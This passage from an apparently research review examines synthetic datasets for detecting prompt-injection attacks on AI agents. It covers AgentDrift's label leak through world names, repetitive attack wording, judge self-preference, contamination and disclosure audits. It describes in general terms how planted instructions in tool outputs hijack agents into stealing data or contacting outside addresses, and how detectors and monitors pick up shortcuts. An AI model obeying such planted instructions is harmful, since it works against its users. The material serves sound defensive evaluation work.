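| Coding | 271 | 96.2% |
| Medical | 293 | 98.2% |
| All | 1,141 | 86.1% |

Always guessing "not attacked" would be right 55.8% of the time. The lookup does far better in the four domains with nearly 300 worlds each, about what six separate pools of 50 would produce. (The total is slightly less than the sum because a few worlds occur in more than one domain.)

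Email avoided the leak only because its six jobs happened to start after a pool was on disk, so they all used the same one. The lookup's score there is lower than always guessing "not attacked" would give, probably because attacked trajectories are the largest of the four categories in email. With no useful information in the names, the lookup predicts "attacked" for most worlds and is right about as often as attacks occur (46% of the time).

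This accident makes email a useful comparison, because email used the same generator, prompts and split rule as the other domains, though its tasks and tools differed. The lookup's failure in email is therefore strong evidence that the separate pools caused the leak.

### Where a reader could have found it

To work out the leak from the documentation, a reader needs to know the order of the jobs, how the jobs obtained their worlds and how the script split the data. A reader who knew only the job order would learn only that the work ran in parallel. One who knew only the intended pools would expect 50 worlds per domain and see no problem. One who knew only the split rule would see that worlds can recur in the test set, but not that they are tied to labels.

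The simplest warning sign is that the dataset has 1,141 worlds, although the plan called for 250. Anyone can check this count and rerun the lookup because every record includes its world. If the release had omitted that field, the names would still have been in the text, but matching them would have taken much more work.

Most of the standard datasheet questions would have missed the leak. The table gives truthful answers to six questions from Gebru and colleagues.

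| Question | Truthful answer for AgentDrift | What it reveals about the leak |
|---|---|---|
| When did you collect the data? | April to June 2026 | Nothing, because the order of jobs within that period caused it |
| What mechanism did you use? | A language model behind an institutional gateway | Nothing |
| Do you recommend a split? | 70/15/15, balanced by category and domain | That the split does not separate worlds, if the reader thinks to ask |
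| Are relationships between records explicit? | Yes, each record includes its world | That records share worlds, but not that worlds predict labels |
| Are there errors or redundancies? | Worlds repeat within categories | The leak, if the creators have looked for it |
| Could the way you collected the data affect future uses? | Yes, names can predict labels | The leak, if the creators have looked for it |

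Pinjari and Saint-Germain could have given a full account in answer to the last two questions, but their datasheet covers only what they consider unanswered in the rest of the paper. It recommends the leaky split without a warning, while the paper says that results on that split are not evidence of injection detection unless users control for the leak. Someone who relied on the datasheet alone would use the data in the way the paper warns against.

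The problem would be harder to overlook if creators were asked more specifically which shared resources each generation job used, and whether jobs for different labels used the same ones. They could answer with the planned and actual numbers of distinct worlds, tasks, tools and other resources. They would then notice a mismatch even if nobody suspected a leak.

Croissant's provenance fields could hold the answer, because MLCommons lets authors apply them to individual records, so a trajectory's entry could identify the job that wrote it and the pool that supplied its world. But the fields MLCommons requires cover basics such as the name, license, creator and publication date. In its metadata editor, NeurIPS encourages authors to describe synthetic data by naming the generator's version, the prompting strategy and any seed data. NeurIPS does not ask whether jobs for different labels shared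 their resources, so an author could follow all this guidance and still miss a leak like AgentDrift's.

### Tasks, addresses and other repeated patterns

AgentDrift's worlds should have been spread across the four categories as its tasks were. Of its 250 task templates, 248 occur in all four categories, so the task is a weak predictor of the label. But the same templates occur in both the training and test sets, so the standard split cannot measure how a detector handles new tasks.

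The text of the attacks is repetitive in ways that a search for duplicates would miss. Of the 7,036 tool outputs with planted instructions, 99.7% are unique, but 28.9% name an address at the same fictitious domain, so a detector could catch many attacks by memorizing that domain. The hard negatives are even more repetitive, and about three-quarters mention the same sum of money. Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute this to the single worked example in each prompt and to the model's tendency to reuse a pattern once it has appeared. They recommend hiding these addresses and sums when testing a detector.

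The position of the planted instruction is also predictable. It is nearly always in the third step in trajectories where the agent obeys to the end, and nearly always in the second step in the other attacks, including the failed ones.

The pipeline assigned each AgentDrift attack one of six goals, such as stealing data or causing direct harm, but the model often wrote much the same attack whatever the goal. The hijacked agent contacts an outside address in 57% of the data-stealing attacks and in 47% to 54% of the attacks for each of the other five goals, most of which should rarely involve outside contact. A reader who compared this list of goals with another dataset's would overestimate the variety of AgentDrift's attacks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain point this out and advise against using the goals as labels for training or testing.

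### The remedies and a larger leak

Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend two ways to control for the leak. Dataset users can replace names, companies and addresses with placeholders that preserve their roles, such as "the user", "a contact" or "an outside address". This keeps the evidence that data is leaving the company but removes the identities a detector could recognize. Alternatively, dataset users can assign each world entirely to the training set or the test set, so that no test trajectory involves a person who appears in the training set.

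Splitting by task does not remove the leak. On a split with no shared task templates, the lookup still had 86.9% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the larger class. DriftNet reached an F1 of 98.3% on that split, but Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that this could partly reflect the leak, because DriftNet reads text that contains names. They leave the tests with placeholders and separate worlds to future work.

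An outside team soon tried both remedies. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on AgentDrift and measured their AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked trajectory higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). They found no detectable drop in any of 25 comparisons when they split the data so that the training and test sets shared no worlds. Hiding the names changed the AUROC of a simple word-counting classifier by at most 0.001.

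These results do not mean that the leak was harmless. Some of the detectors never read names, so they could not have exploited it. The word-counting classifier does read them, but it already had an AUROC of 0.999 and could use other clues. Abbasi and colleagues found that each category has its own characteristic wording, so a classifier can tell the categories apart even without names. The token "2026", for instance, occurs in 74% of the benign training trajectories and 85% of the failed attacks, but in only 5% of the successful attacks and none of the hard negatives.

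Pinjari and Saint-Germain had considered this risk but thought it was limited because attacked and harmless trajectories share a generator, worlds and tools, so the generator's style should not separate them. However, their own counts contradict the claim that the worlds are shared in four domains. The generator was the same, but it used a different prompt for each kind of trajectory, which could easily have produced different wording.

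They also pointed to a simple classifier that found only 55.4% of attacks. It used six features, including the number of steps, outside addresses and matches from a list of 26 suspicious terms, so it could not detect that an ordinary token such as "2026" identifies the category. A full word count would have been almost as easy to run and would have revealed the larger problem before release.

Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on recorded runs from AgentDojo, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. This is consistent with the detectors having learned AgentDrift's wording, but the two datasets also differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of a successful attack. Abbasi and colleagues say they cannot tell which difference is responsible.

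The AgentDrift paper names the model that generated its data, so it is possible to test whether a monitor from the same model family has an advantage. Llama 3.3 70B, which is from that family, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were given the same monitoring prompt, without further training on AgentDrift or AgentDojo. Llama scored 0.856 on AgentDrift and Claude scored 0.817, while on AgentDojo they scored 0.930 and 0.934 respectively. This suggests that familiarity with its family's output gave Llama a small advantage on AgentDrift, though the models also differ in capability.

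### The missing prompts and scripts

Pinjari and Saint-Germain withhold the generation prompts and scripts so that others cannot use them as a ready-made attack generator. They do outline the prompts, each of which combines general instructions, the rules and worked example for one kind of trajectory, and the details of the task and world. Readers therefore know that each kind had its own example, but cannot see which words came from it. Abbasi and colleagues had to infer the differences in wording from the finished data, and they recommend that benchmark creators release their prompts and scripts.

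The concern about misuse applies less to the code that created and saved the worlds, because it deals with fictional people and their contacts, not attacks. Publishing that code would let others check the account of how the leak arose.

For the next release, Pinjari and Saint-Germain plan to create one pool of worlds per domain before any job starts. They also want to use several generator models and draw addresses and sums from a large random list. These changes should remove the leak through names and much of the repetition, but they may not remove the differences in wording if each category keeps its own prompt and example. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that hard negatives should share templates with attacked trajectories, which would address the wording differences more directly.

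## Experiments on whether shared origin changes scores

ATBench and AgentDrift do not show how much a shared pipeline raises a score, because several things changed at once in both. A controlled experiment can change one thing at a time. Published experiments cover parts of the question, but most test translation, coding or reasoning, and few deal with agent safety.

### Fine-tuning on ATBench's own pipeline

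*ATBench* reports the most direct experiment, which fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 2,000 new trajectories generated with the benchmark's pipeline. The new trajectories cover the same risk categories as the test but use freshly sampled scenarios, tools and risk combinations, and the paper states that they are disjoint from the released benchmark. The last column below shows the score expected from random guessing.

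| Measure (%) | Before training | After training | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, correct verdict | 81.0 | 87.6 | 50.0 |
| ATBench, correct risk source | 6.6 | 32.2 | 12.5 |
| ATBench, correct failure mode | 3.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| ATBench, correct harm | 8.2 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

R-Judge comes from another research group, so the gain on it shows that some of what the model learned transfers. With 564 cases, the 95% interval for that gain is about 2 to 11 points. The interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, and the team reports only one run.

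The gain on risk sources is much larger, but as with AgentDoG's lead in diagnosis, the model may have learned either the taxonomy's labels or patterns in the generator's output. Every training record carried the lab's labels and came from the lab's pipeline, so the same gain would be expected under either explanation.

The scores before training suggest that labels account for some of the improvement after training. Qwen3.5-4B initially scored below random guessing on all three diagnoses, so it was probably misusing the categories or the answer format. Training could correct that without teaching the model anything about safety.

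The R-Judge result can't settle whether shared origin changes scores, because the team measured only the fine-tuned model's verdicts on R-Judge and only its diagnoses on ATBench. Before fine-tuning, the model's ATBench verdicts were right 45.9% of the time. Measuring them again after fine-tuning would at least have shown whether the model improved more on ATBench, which comes from the same pipeline as its training data, than on R-Judge.

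### Judges that favor their own students

Shared origin can also affect scores through the model that grades the answers, which matters for any agent test that uses a language model to judge whether the agent behaved safely. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this with ordinary chat questions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other.

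Their preference leakage score compares how a student fares under its own generator and under the other one. Let WR(i, j) be the share of comparisons that the student of model i wins when model j judges, and let AVG be the mean of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The excess for that student is

(WR(i, i) − AVG) / AVG

and the score is the average excess for the two students in a pair. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own generator and 40% under the other, AVG is 50% and the score is 10/50, or 20%.

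Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a generator and judge can be related: they can be the same model, one can inherit from the other, or they can belong to the same family. The table gives results for students built on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the starting pair.

| Relation | How the team created it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Each generator judged | 23.6% |
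| Inheritance | A model trained on the judge's answers wrote the new student's data | 19.3% with the same prompts, 22.3% with new ones |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged | 2.8% |

Inheritance matters most for documentation. Adding a model between the judge and the student barely reduced the effect, so a dataset card that names only "our in-house model" as the generator can omit a close relation to the judge. The card would also have to list the models whose output the in-house model was trained on.

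The effect was absent when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students. The score was −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for students built on Qwen 2.5, while the other pairs scored between 16% and 28%. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama write too similarly for either judge to prefer one style over the other. A shared name in the documentation is therefore a warning of bias, but readers can't tell from it how large the bias is.

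Much of the effect seems to come from style. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify which of the three generators had taught a student model, and it was right 82.4% of the time, although the judges could not reliably recognize their own students. In a separate test with Gemini 2.0 as one of the judges, rewriting the answers to remove style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Fine-tuning therefore passes on a generator's habits, which makes the second explanation of the ATBench result plausible. The effect was also strongest in the smallest students, and many guard models are small.

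ATBench compares a guard's verdict with a fixed label, so no judge can favor the guard. Mathematical questions, which also have fixed answers, showed the least leakage. The percentages in the table therefore poorly predict scores on a benchmark of finished trajectories, but they do apply to tests in which a model judges what an agent did.

### Models tested on benchmarks they built

The best evidence against a large effect comes from code security. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that generates web application tasks for other models to program. The pipeline also writes tests to check whether the resulting code works, and exploits that try to break into it. GPT-5 directed the building of 40 scenarios, with sample solutions from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Coder.

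The team then built 40 alternative scenarios with none of those models. Gemini 3 Pro directed the work and supplied solutions along with Llama 3.3 70B, Codestral and Grok 4. The team tested fourteen models on both sets of scenarios, including the eight that had helped build them and six that had not. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a rank correlation (where 1 means an identical order) of 0.93 for working code and 0.91 for code that was also secure.

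The builders could have a modest advantage even if the correlation is high, so von Arx and colleagues checked for one directly. They fitted a line through the six neutral models' scores to predict a model's score on one test from its score on the other, which corrects for any difference in difficulty. If building a test helped, the builders would score higher on their own test than the line predicted. Neither group did so systematically.

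This is a strong null result because the team replaced every model in the pipeline at once and gave the same fourteen models both tests. An advantage of about ten points would have been hard to miss, but one of a few points could have gone undetected because the line was fitted to only six models. Those six neutral models are also not entirely neutral, since each is related to a builder, and five are related to builders of the first test. But if whole families benefited, those five would have shifted the line, and the builders of the second test would have stood out against it.

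Two other studies did find that models do better on tests they wrote. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, then had all three translate them into English. Each model ranked itself first when it judged the translations of its own texts. When an independent metric judged them instead, models still had an advantage on their own texts, but the average fell from between 0.26 and 0.55 of a place in a ranking of three to between 0.09 and 0.24.

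*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models on tests they had generated themselves and on tests written by people. Relative to the average of a reference group, models gained 10% on their own mathematics tests and 6% on their own language tests. The study separately measured three possible causes: wrong answer keys, choice of topic, and style. Wrong keys accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language. A model that writes a wrong answer into the key gets a point when it gives the same answer on the test.

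That may explain why von Arx and colleagues found no effect. Their pipeline runs each exploit and keeps it only if it succeeds against a vulnerable program and fails against a secured version, so a builder can't easily turn its own mistake into the right answer. They too credit this feedback with limiting self-bias.

The null result from Von Arx and colleagues should therefore carry over best to agent tests in which software checks the outcome, such as whether money left the account. It should carry over less well to trajectories like StepGen's, where a plan sets the label and a model confirms it by reading the text. The experiment also covered only models that built a test. Von Arx and colleagues trained no model on their scenarios, so they can't rule out an advantage for a model like AgentDoG, which learned from the output of the pipeline that wrote its test.

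### Training on items that resemble the test

In 2023, Yang and colleagues (not the team behind ATBench-Claw) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded benchmark questions. Its scores rose to GPT-4's level, as Angulo and colleagues recount, and filters that look for shared runs of words did not catch the reworded questions. This was a disguised form of copying, because the model had in effect seen the questions before it was tested.

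In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) asked whether such training also helps with questions that have no counterpart in the training data. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, whatever the wording. The training item may therefore pose a more general problem than the test item. By that definition, the invoice and the refund are nearly semantic duplicates, because a guard that has learned to stop at changed bank details can handle both.

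The team split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the other. The benchmarks were MuSR (reasoning problems about stories), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), and MBPP (short programming tasks).

| Training data | MuSR, unseen half | ZebraLogic, unseen half | MBPP, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies of the other half | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
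| Semantic duplicates of the other half | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, the model gained over 20 points on the half of the questions it had not seen in any form. Training on texts about similar topics produced almost no gain, so familiarity with the subject doesn't explain the improvement. Test records that a team holds back from its own pipeline's output have the same relation to the training data as that unseen half.

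Results on the other two benchmarks are less clear. Semantic duplicates left ZebraLogic scores unchanged or lowered them. They raised MBPP scores, but they also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests real learning. Accuracy on MuSR's comparison benchmark stayed flat, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, so an improvement might not have shown up. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning in the training answers, and some of the gain probably comes from the quality of that reasoning.

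Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a smaller dose of duplicates, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of MuSR questions, four for each question in one half. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than versions trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse during training.

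In that experiment, 5% of the training data resembled the test, while in the ATBench experiment all 2,000 trajectories came from the test's own pipeline. Nobody has measured how many of those trajectories are semantic duplicates of test cases. The usual filters would help little, because no single method Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found.

### Holding out tools, domains and datasets

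Some studies closer to agent safety leave part of the data out of training and test on that part. One example is the check by Zheng and colleagues on held-out risk sources, where accuracy fell by only two points. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) does something similar with tools, configuring a defense on 55 file-system tasks and testing it on 295 tasks in eight other environments, including a database, a shop and the code-hosting service GitLab. Attacks on three unprotected agents succeeded in 59%, 41% and 63% of the held-out tasks. With the defense, the rates fell to 6%, 0% and 7%, so the defense did not need familiar tools to work.

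*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) trains a guard for web agents on four domains at a time and tests it on the fifth. Accuracy averaged 90.8% on the held-out domain and about 93% on the training domains. The paper cites this small gap as evidence that the guard did not rely on artifacts of the synthesis. The gap is good evidence against artifacts specific to one domain, but an artifact common to the synthetic data in all five would help the guard just as much on the held-out domain.

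The gap is wider when the whole test dataset is new. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was absent from training. Another classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

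Several of Fomin's datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a detector that recognizes the dataset can infer the label, much as it could from the names in AgentDrift. This doesn't explain the whole gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both. Fomin's result shows that origin in a broad sense matters for detectors. But a new dataset brings new authors, sources, formats and risks all at once, so the effect can't be divided among the rungs of the ladder.

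*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) has a smaller version of the same problem. In its hardest test, both the family of risks and the agent under attack are new, so a change in the results could come from either. A cleaner comparison in the paper keeps the attacks fixed and changes only the agent.

A model can also do poorly on held-out data without having learned patterns specific to the generator of its training data. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained agents to imitate either a teacher that works safely or one that ignores safety. One of the agents was a Llama 3.2 model doing customer-management tasks. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

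They also prove, for a simple control problem, that the best safe strategy can change much more sharply between tasks than the best strategy without safety requirements. A guard or agent may therefore lose accuracy on unfamiliar tasks even if its training data had no artifacts. To isolate the effect of shared origin, an experiment has to compare models that face equally unfamiliar tasks.

### Crossing generators with taxonomies

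No agent safety study appears to have held out the generator model while keeping the taxonomy the same. An experiment that varied the generator and the taxonomy independently would separate the explanations that are confounded in the ATBench experiment.

One design combines two generators, A and B, with two taxonomies, X and Y. Each of the four combinations produces a training pool and a separate test set. All four use the same prompts (apart from the risk definitions), filters and share of unsafe records. Training and test tools come from separate collections. The experimenters then fine-tune the same base model on each pool and score all four guards on all four test sets.

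That gives 16 scores, four for each cell of the table below. The numbers are invented, and the untrained model scores 70%.

| Average accuracy | Test has the same taxonomy as training | Test has a different taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Same generator | 86% | 82% |
| Different generator | 80% | 78% |

Every pool and every test contributes once to each cell, so it doesn't matter if A writes better training data than B or if the tests on Y are harder. Sharing a generator adds 5 points on average (84 against 79), and sharing a taxonomy adds 3 (83 against 80). The bottom right cell is still 8 points above the untrained model, and that gain depends on neither a shared generator nor a shared taxonomy. If the top and bottom rows were equal, the null result of von Arx and colleagues would extend to trained guards.

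These scores must be safe-or-unsafe verdicts, because a guard trained on Y was not trained on X's category names. Diagnoses are comparable only in the left column, but those comparisons are enough to resolve the ATBench puzzle. Qwen3.5-4B could be trained on another generator's trajectories with the same labels. The labels would explain the gain if the model still named the right risk source about 32% of the time, whereas patterns specific to the original generator would explain it if accuracy stayed near 7%.

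The two generators must really differ. Li and colleagues' results support choosing models from different developers, neither trained on the other's output, though the GPT-4o and Llama pair shows that even this may not be enough. A classifier like theirs can quickly check the choice. If it can't distinguish A's records from B's, the experiment effectively has only one generator. The base model should be unrelated to both generators.

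Five training runs per pool would make 20 runs, each about the size of the one in *ATBench*, which is a modest amount of compute. Each pool needs repeated runs because a score near 80% on 1,000 trajectories already has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, before any variation between runs.

All six disclosures come into play:

- **Generator model:** the version in every role, because replacing the planner but leaving the old model to imitate the tools would produce a mixture.
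- **Prompts:** the full text, so that B receives the same instructions and worked examples as A.
- **Seed taxonomy:** definitions and sampling weights for X and Y, with a table of the categories that match. If most of Y is X under other names, the right-hand column means little.
- **Filtering steps:** rejection counts for each generator, since a filter that discards half of B's records and a tenth of A's leaves pools of different difficulty.
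- **Tool environment:** original identifiers, to keep related tools out of both training and test.
- **Overlap:** measurements between every pool and every test, including a search for semantic duplicates.

Shanghai AI Laboratory already has much of the material for these experiments. The pool behind *AgentDoG 1.5* covers 5,973 tools and tool servers, and each example is indexed by risk source, failure mode and harm. It includes seven risk sources that ATBench lacks, so the lab could assemble a training set that shares no risk sources with the benchmark, although a taxonomy from another group would be a stricter test. To produce the pool with a different generator, the lab would only have to run its existing pipeline with another model. Outsiders would have trouble doing this because the lab has not published its generation prompts.

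## How often papers make these disclosures

No published audit has sampled agent safety datasets and counted how many disclose the six facts. Researchers have instead audited papers that introduce agent benchmarks, reports of benchmark scores, work on generated text, and technical reports on language models. These audits show where gaps are common, but their samples and coding rules differ too much to combine into a single rate. Individual safety papers give more direct evidence, though only from a small, hand-picked sample.

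### Papers that introduce agent benchmarks

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored eight papers that introduced well-known agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, static tests such as MMLU's exam questions. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five fields: the version of the benchmark, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost, and a count of failures by type. The agent papers averaged 0.38, and the papers on older tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models.

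A single auditor scored all twelve papers in one pass. The auditor had only the abstract and code repository for two of the agent papers because their web versions failed to load. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor might change two or three scores. Three half-point changes would shift either average by less than 0.1, so the gap would remain.

They suggest that the field for surrounding software, which does not apply to the older tests, lowers the agent papers' average, but their own scores show that it raises it. The agent papers averaged 0.44 in that field, and without it their overall average would fall to 0.36.

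The audit provides little evidence about provenance. None of its five fields covers who or what wrote the test items, and all eight agent benchmarks measure ability, not safety. The closest match to the six disclosures is the field for surrounding software, which includes the agent's tools. Seven of the eight papers got half marks for describing the tools in some form without giving a fingerprint of the test environment that would let others retrieve exactly the same software. A safety dataset that names a public tool collection without its release date has a similar gap.

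### Statements about contamination

The August 2026 audit by Angulo and colleagues concerns independence more directly. They used their five types of contamination to code 38 documents: 12 system cards (developers' reports on new models), 19 benchmark papers and 7 reports by outside evaluators. Two coders who had not helped design the scheme searched each document for a statement about each type. No document addressed all five.

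| Type of contamination | Full statement | Full or partial statement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired (21 documents where it could occur) | 5% | 38% |

The distributional row matters most for synthetic safety data, because it covers shared tools, generators and pipelines. Its 8% amounts to three documents.

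The two coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across the audit's eight variables, κ ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. One coder who recoded five documents reached 0.84 against their own earlier codes.

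A low κ can be misleading when nearly every answer is "absent". Suppose one coder marks all 29 documents as absent and the other finds a partial statement in six. They agree on 23 of 29, or 79%. But chance agreement is also 79%, because the first coder always answers "absent", so κ is 0. Angulo and colleagues report the same 79% agreement and κ of 0 for derivative contamination. The low κ reflects how rare such statements are, and the audit can't show whether coders would agree about a document that had one.

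The rate for acquired contamination is the least reliable in the table, because the coders agreed on only 55% of documents and many of their disputes were about whether the question applied. The finding that no document covers all five types is more reliable, since none had a full statement on derivative contamination.

The sample limits what the audit can show about safety datasets. Half of the original 41 documents came from seven organizations, whose reports tend to follow house templates. The coders also examined only the first capability score in each document's main text, which excluded safety evaluations by design. Benchmark papers disclosed more than system cards or outside reports did on seven of the eight variables, which is mildly encouraging for dataset papers.

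For generated data, the survey by Zhang and colleagues compared what eight works on text had evaluated. Only one explicitly evaluated contamination, and another did so partially. The first is itself a study of contamination, so none of the works that generate or assemble data made a full check. Zhang and colleagues chose the eight to represent families of methods, and two of the works steer or verify a model's answers instead of building a dataset, so the comparison is only illustrative and can't show how often papers evaluate contamination. The survey also covers agent data, mostly about robots and simulated physical systems. Its overview of that data lists metrics for validity, fidelity, diversity, utility and safety, but none for contamination.

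Medicine seems to have a similar problem. The survey *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) concludes that few studies describe the generator, prompt, temperature and filters in enough detail for others to reconstruct them.

### Overlap statements for language models

Three audits have counted how many language model developers report overlap between training and test data. The earliest, *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* by Zhang and colleagues, examined the flagship models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Nine developers passed. Four had released their training data, and the other five had published overlap figures along with the method used.

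*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, and no company disclosed overlap. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of those items to 41 model releases, and none met the requirement for overlap.

The audits used different criteria, so the fall from nine to zero does not show that developers became more secretive. OLMo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 all passed the first audit and failed the last. In the first audit, models got credit for open training data, or for specific figures with a clear method, whatever the method's quality. Islam and Zaman did not give credit for overlap measured only on selected benchmarks, because that leaves the other reported scores unexplained.

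The stricter audits show that openness about training data does not guarantee an overlap statement. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the Index and earned every point for training data and computing resources, yet it had no overlap statement. In the audit by Islam and Zaman, 14 releases gave substantial access to training code and data resources, and all 14 failed on overlap. Outsiders could compute the overlap for such models themselves.

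The Index has the most reliable coding of the three. Two researchers independently made each of the 1,300 decisions and disagreed on 138, and companies could then challenge their scores. Islam and Zaman used GPT-5.6 to draft their codes, then both checked every decision in turn. The second could see what the first had accepted, so they report no measure of agreement.

### Six disclosures in five safety papers

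Agent safety papers could be better or worse than these neighbours. The table below checks five agent safety papers for the six disclosures. Two of the papers present benchmarks that test finished runs or live agents without training a model. One is by Chen and colleagues. The other, *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), uses 596 trajectories to test whether a model can spot dangerous mistakes that an agent makes without being attacked.

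"Reported" means another team could compare its own dataset on that point, and "partly" means something important is missing. The marks for the two benchmarks are based only on the main text, and an appendix may contain more.

| Paper | Generator | Prompts | Taxonomy | Filters | Tools | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDrift | Reported | Partly | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
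| *AgentDoG* | Not found | Partly | Reported | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| *ATBench* | Partly | Not found | Reported | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Chen and colleagues | Not in main text | Reported | Reported | Partly | Reported | Not in main text |
| Wang and colleagues | Not in main text | Not in main text | Reported | Partly | Partly | Not in main text |

These marks come from one reading of a chosen sample, and some are debatable. For example, *ATBench* gets "partly" for overlap because its statement covers only its own fine-tuning experiment.

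**Taxonomy.** All five papers define their risk categories. Wang and colleagues give the most useful definitions because they also explain how to choose between categories. In one example, an address lookup fails and the agent invents a hotel's address, which they label a factual error. If the agent had claimed that the lookup succeeded, it would be an error about the state of the task. When a step seems to fit several categories, annotators follow a fixed order that begins with whether the user authorized the action. Another team could use these rules to match its own categories to those of Wang and colleagues.

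**Filters.** All five papers describe their filters, but only the AgentDrift paper gives a full count of rejections by reason. Wang and colleagues come close for the human review stage: "Three annotators independently reviewed 1,147 candidate trajectories". All three accepted 685 and all three rejected 131. The team discarded the other 331 (29% of the total), on which the annotators disagreed. The test therefore probably contains few borderline cases, so a model may score higher on it than it would have on the original candidates. The main text doesn't give rejection counts for the earlier automatic checks or explain how the team chose the final 536 synthetic trajectories from the 685 that passed.

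Chen and colleagues had experts check the tools and grading criteria of each case and remove scenarios they considered too simple. The main text doesn't report how many cases the experts removed or how they judged simplicity. They may have judged it by reading a case or by watching a particular model solve it. The second method would filter out cases that the model can solve, which can distort rankings.

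Chen and colleagues say their agent's tools are "sandboxed mock interfaces rather than live MCP server integrations". A model writes new tools for each case, including the values they return, so the tools don't come from a public collection that others may have used in training data. The model may still give its tools similar names and behaviour across cases. Wang and colleagues started from 30 handwritten specifications that include tool interfaces, some of them adapted from earlier benchmarks. The main text doesn't name those benchmarks, so a reader can't tell which guard models have already seen the tools.

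**Prompts.** Chen and colleagues again give the clearest disclosure: "All prompts used in our pipeline are provided in Appendix J." Publishing the prompts also made it possible to compare them with those of Xiong and colleagues, scrutiny that teams avoid when they leave their prompts unpublished. AgentDrift only outlines its prompts.

### Which papers name their generator

The generator's name is easier to look up than the other entries, so the table below extends the comparison to twelve papers from 2026.

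| Paper | What the paper discloses about the generator |
|---|---|
| AgentDrift | A compressed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, April to June 2026, temperature 0.8 |
| *ToolSafe* | gpt-4o-2024-0806 for the agent's runs in the largest part of the test |
| *AgentAtlas* | Claude Opus 4.7 for every item and the answer key |
| *StepGuard* | GLM-5.1 for nearly every job |
| *SingGuard-NSFA* | A list of 74 open models |
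| *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* | GPT-5.6-Sol for the 10,000 templates |
| *ATBench* | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
| *RePolicy* | An "API-based language model" |
| *AgentDoG* | No name |
| ATBench-Claw and ATBench-Codex | No name, but the same generation engine as before |
| Chen and colleagues | Four agents with separate roles, but no model name in the main text |
| Wang and colleagues | "The model", without a name in the main text |

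Seven of the twelve papers name at least one generator. That is more than one might expect from audits of neighbouring fields, but the papers were hand-picked, so the count can't establish how common the practice is. AgentDrift gives the most detail, listing the model, the dates and the temperature.

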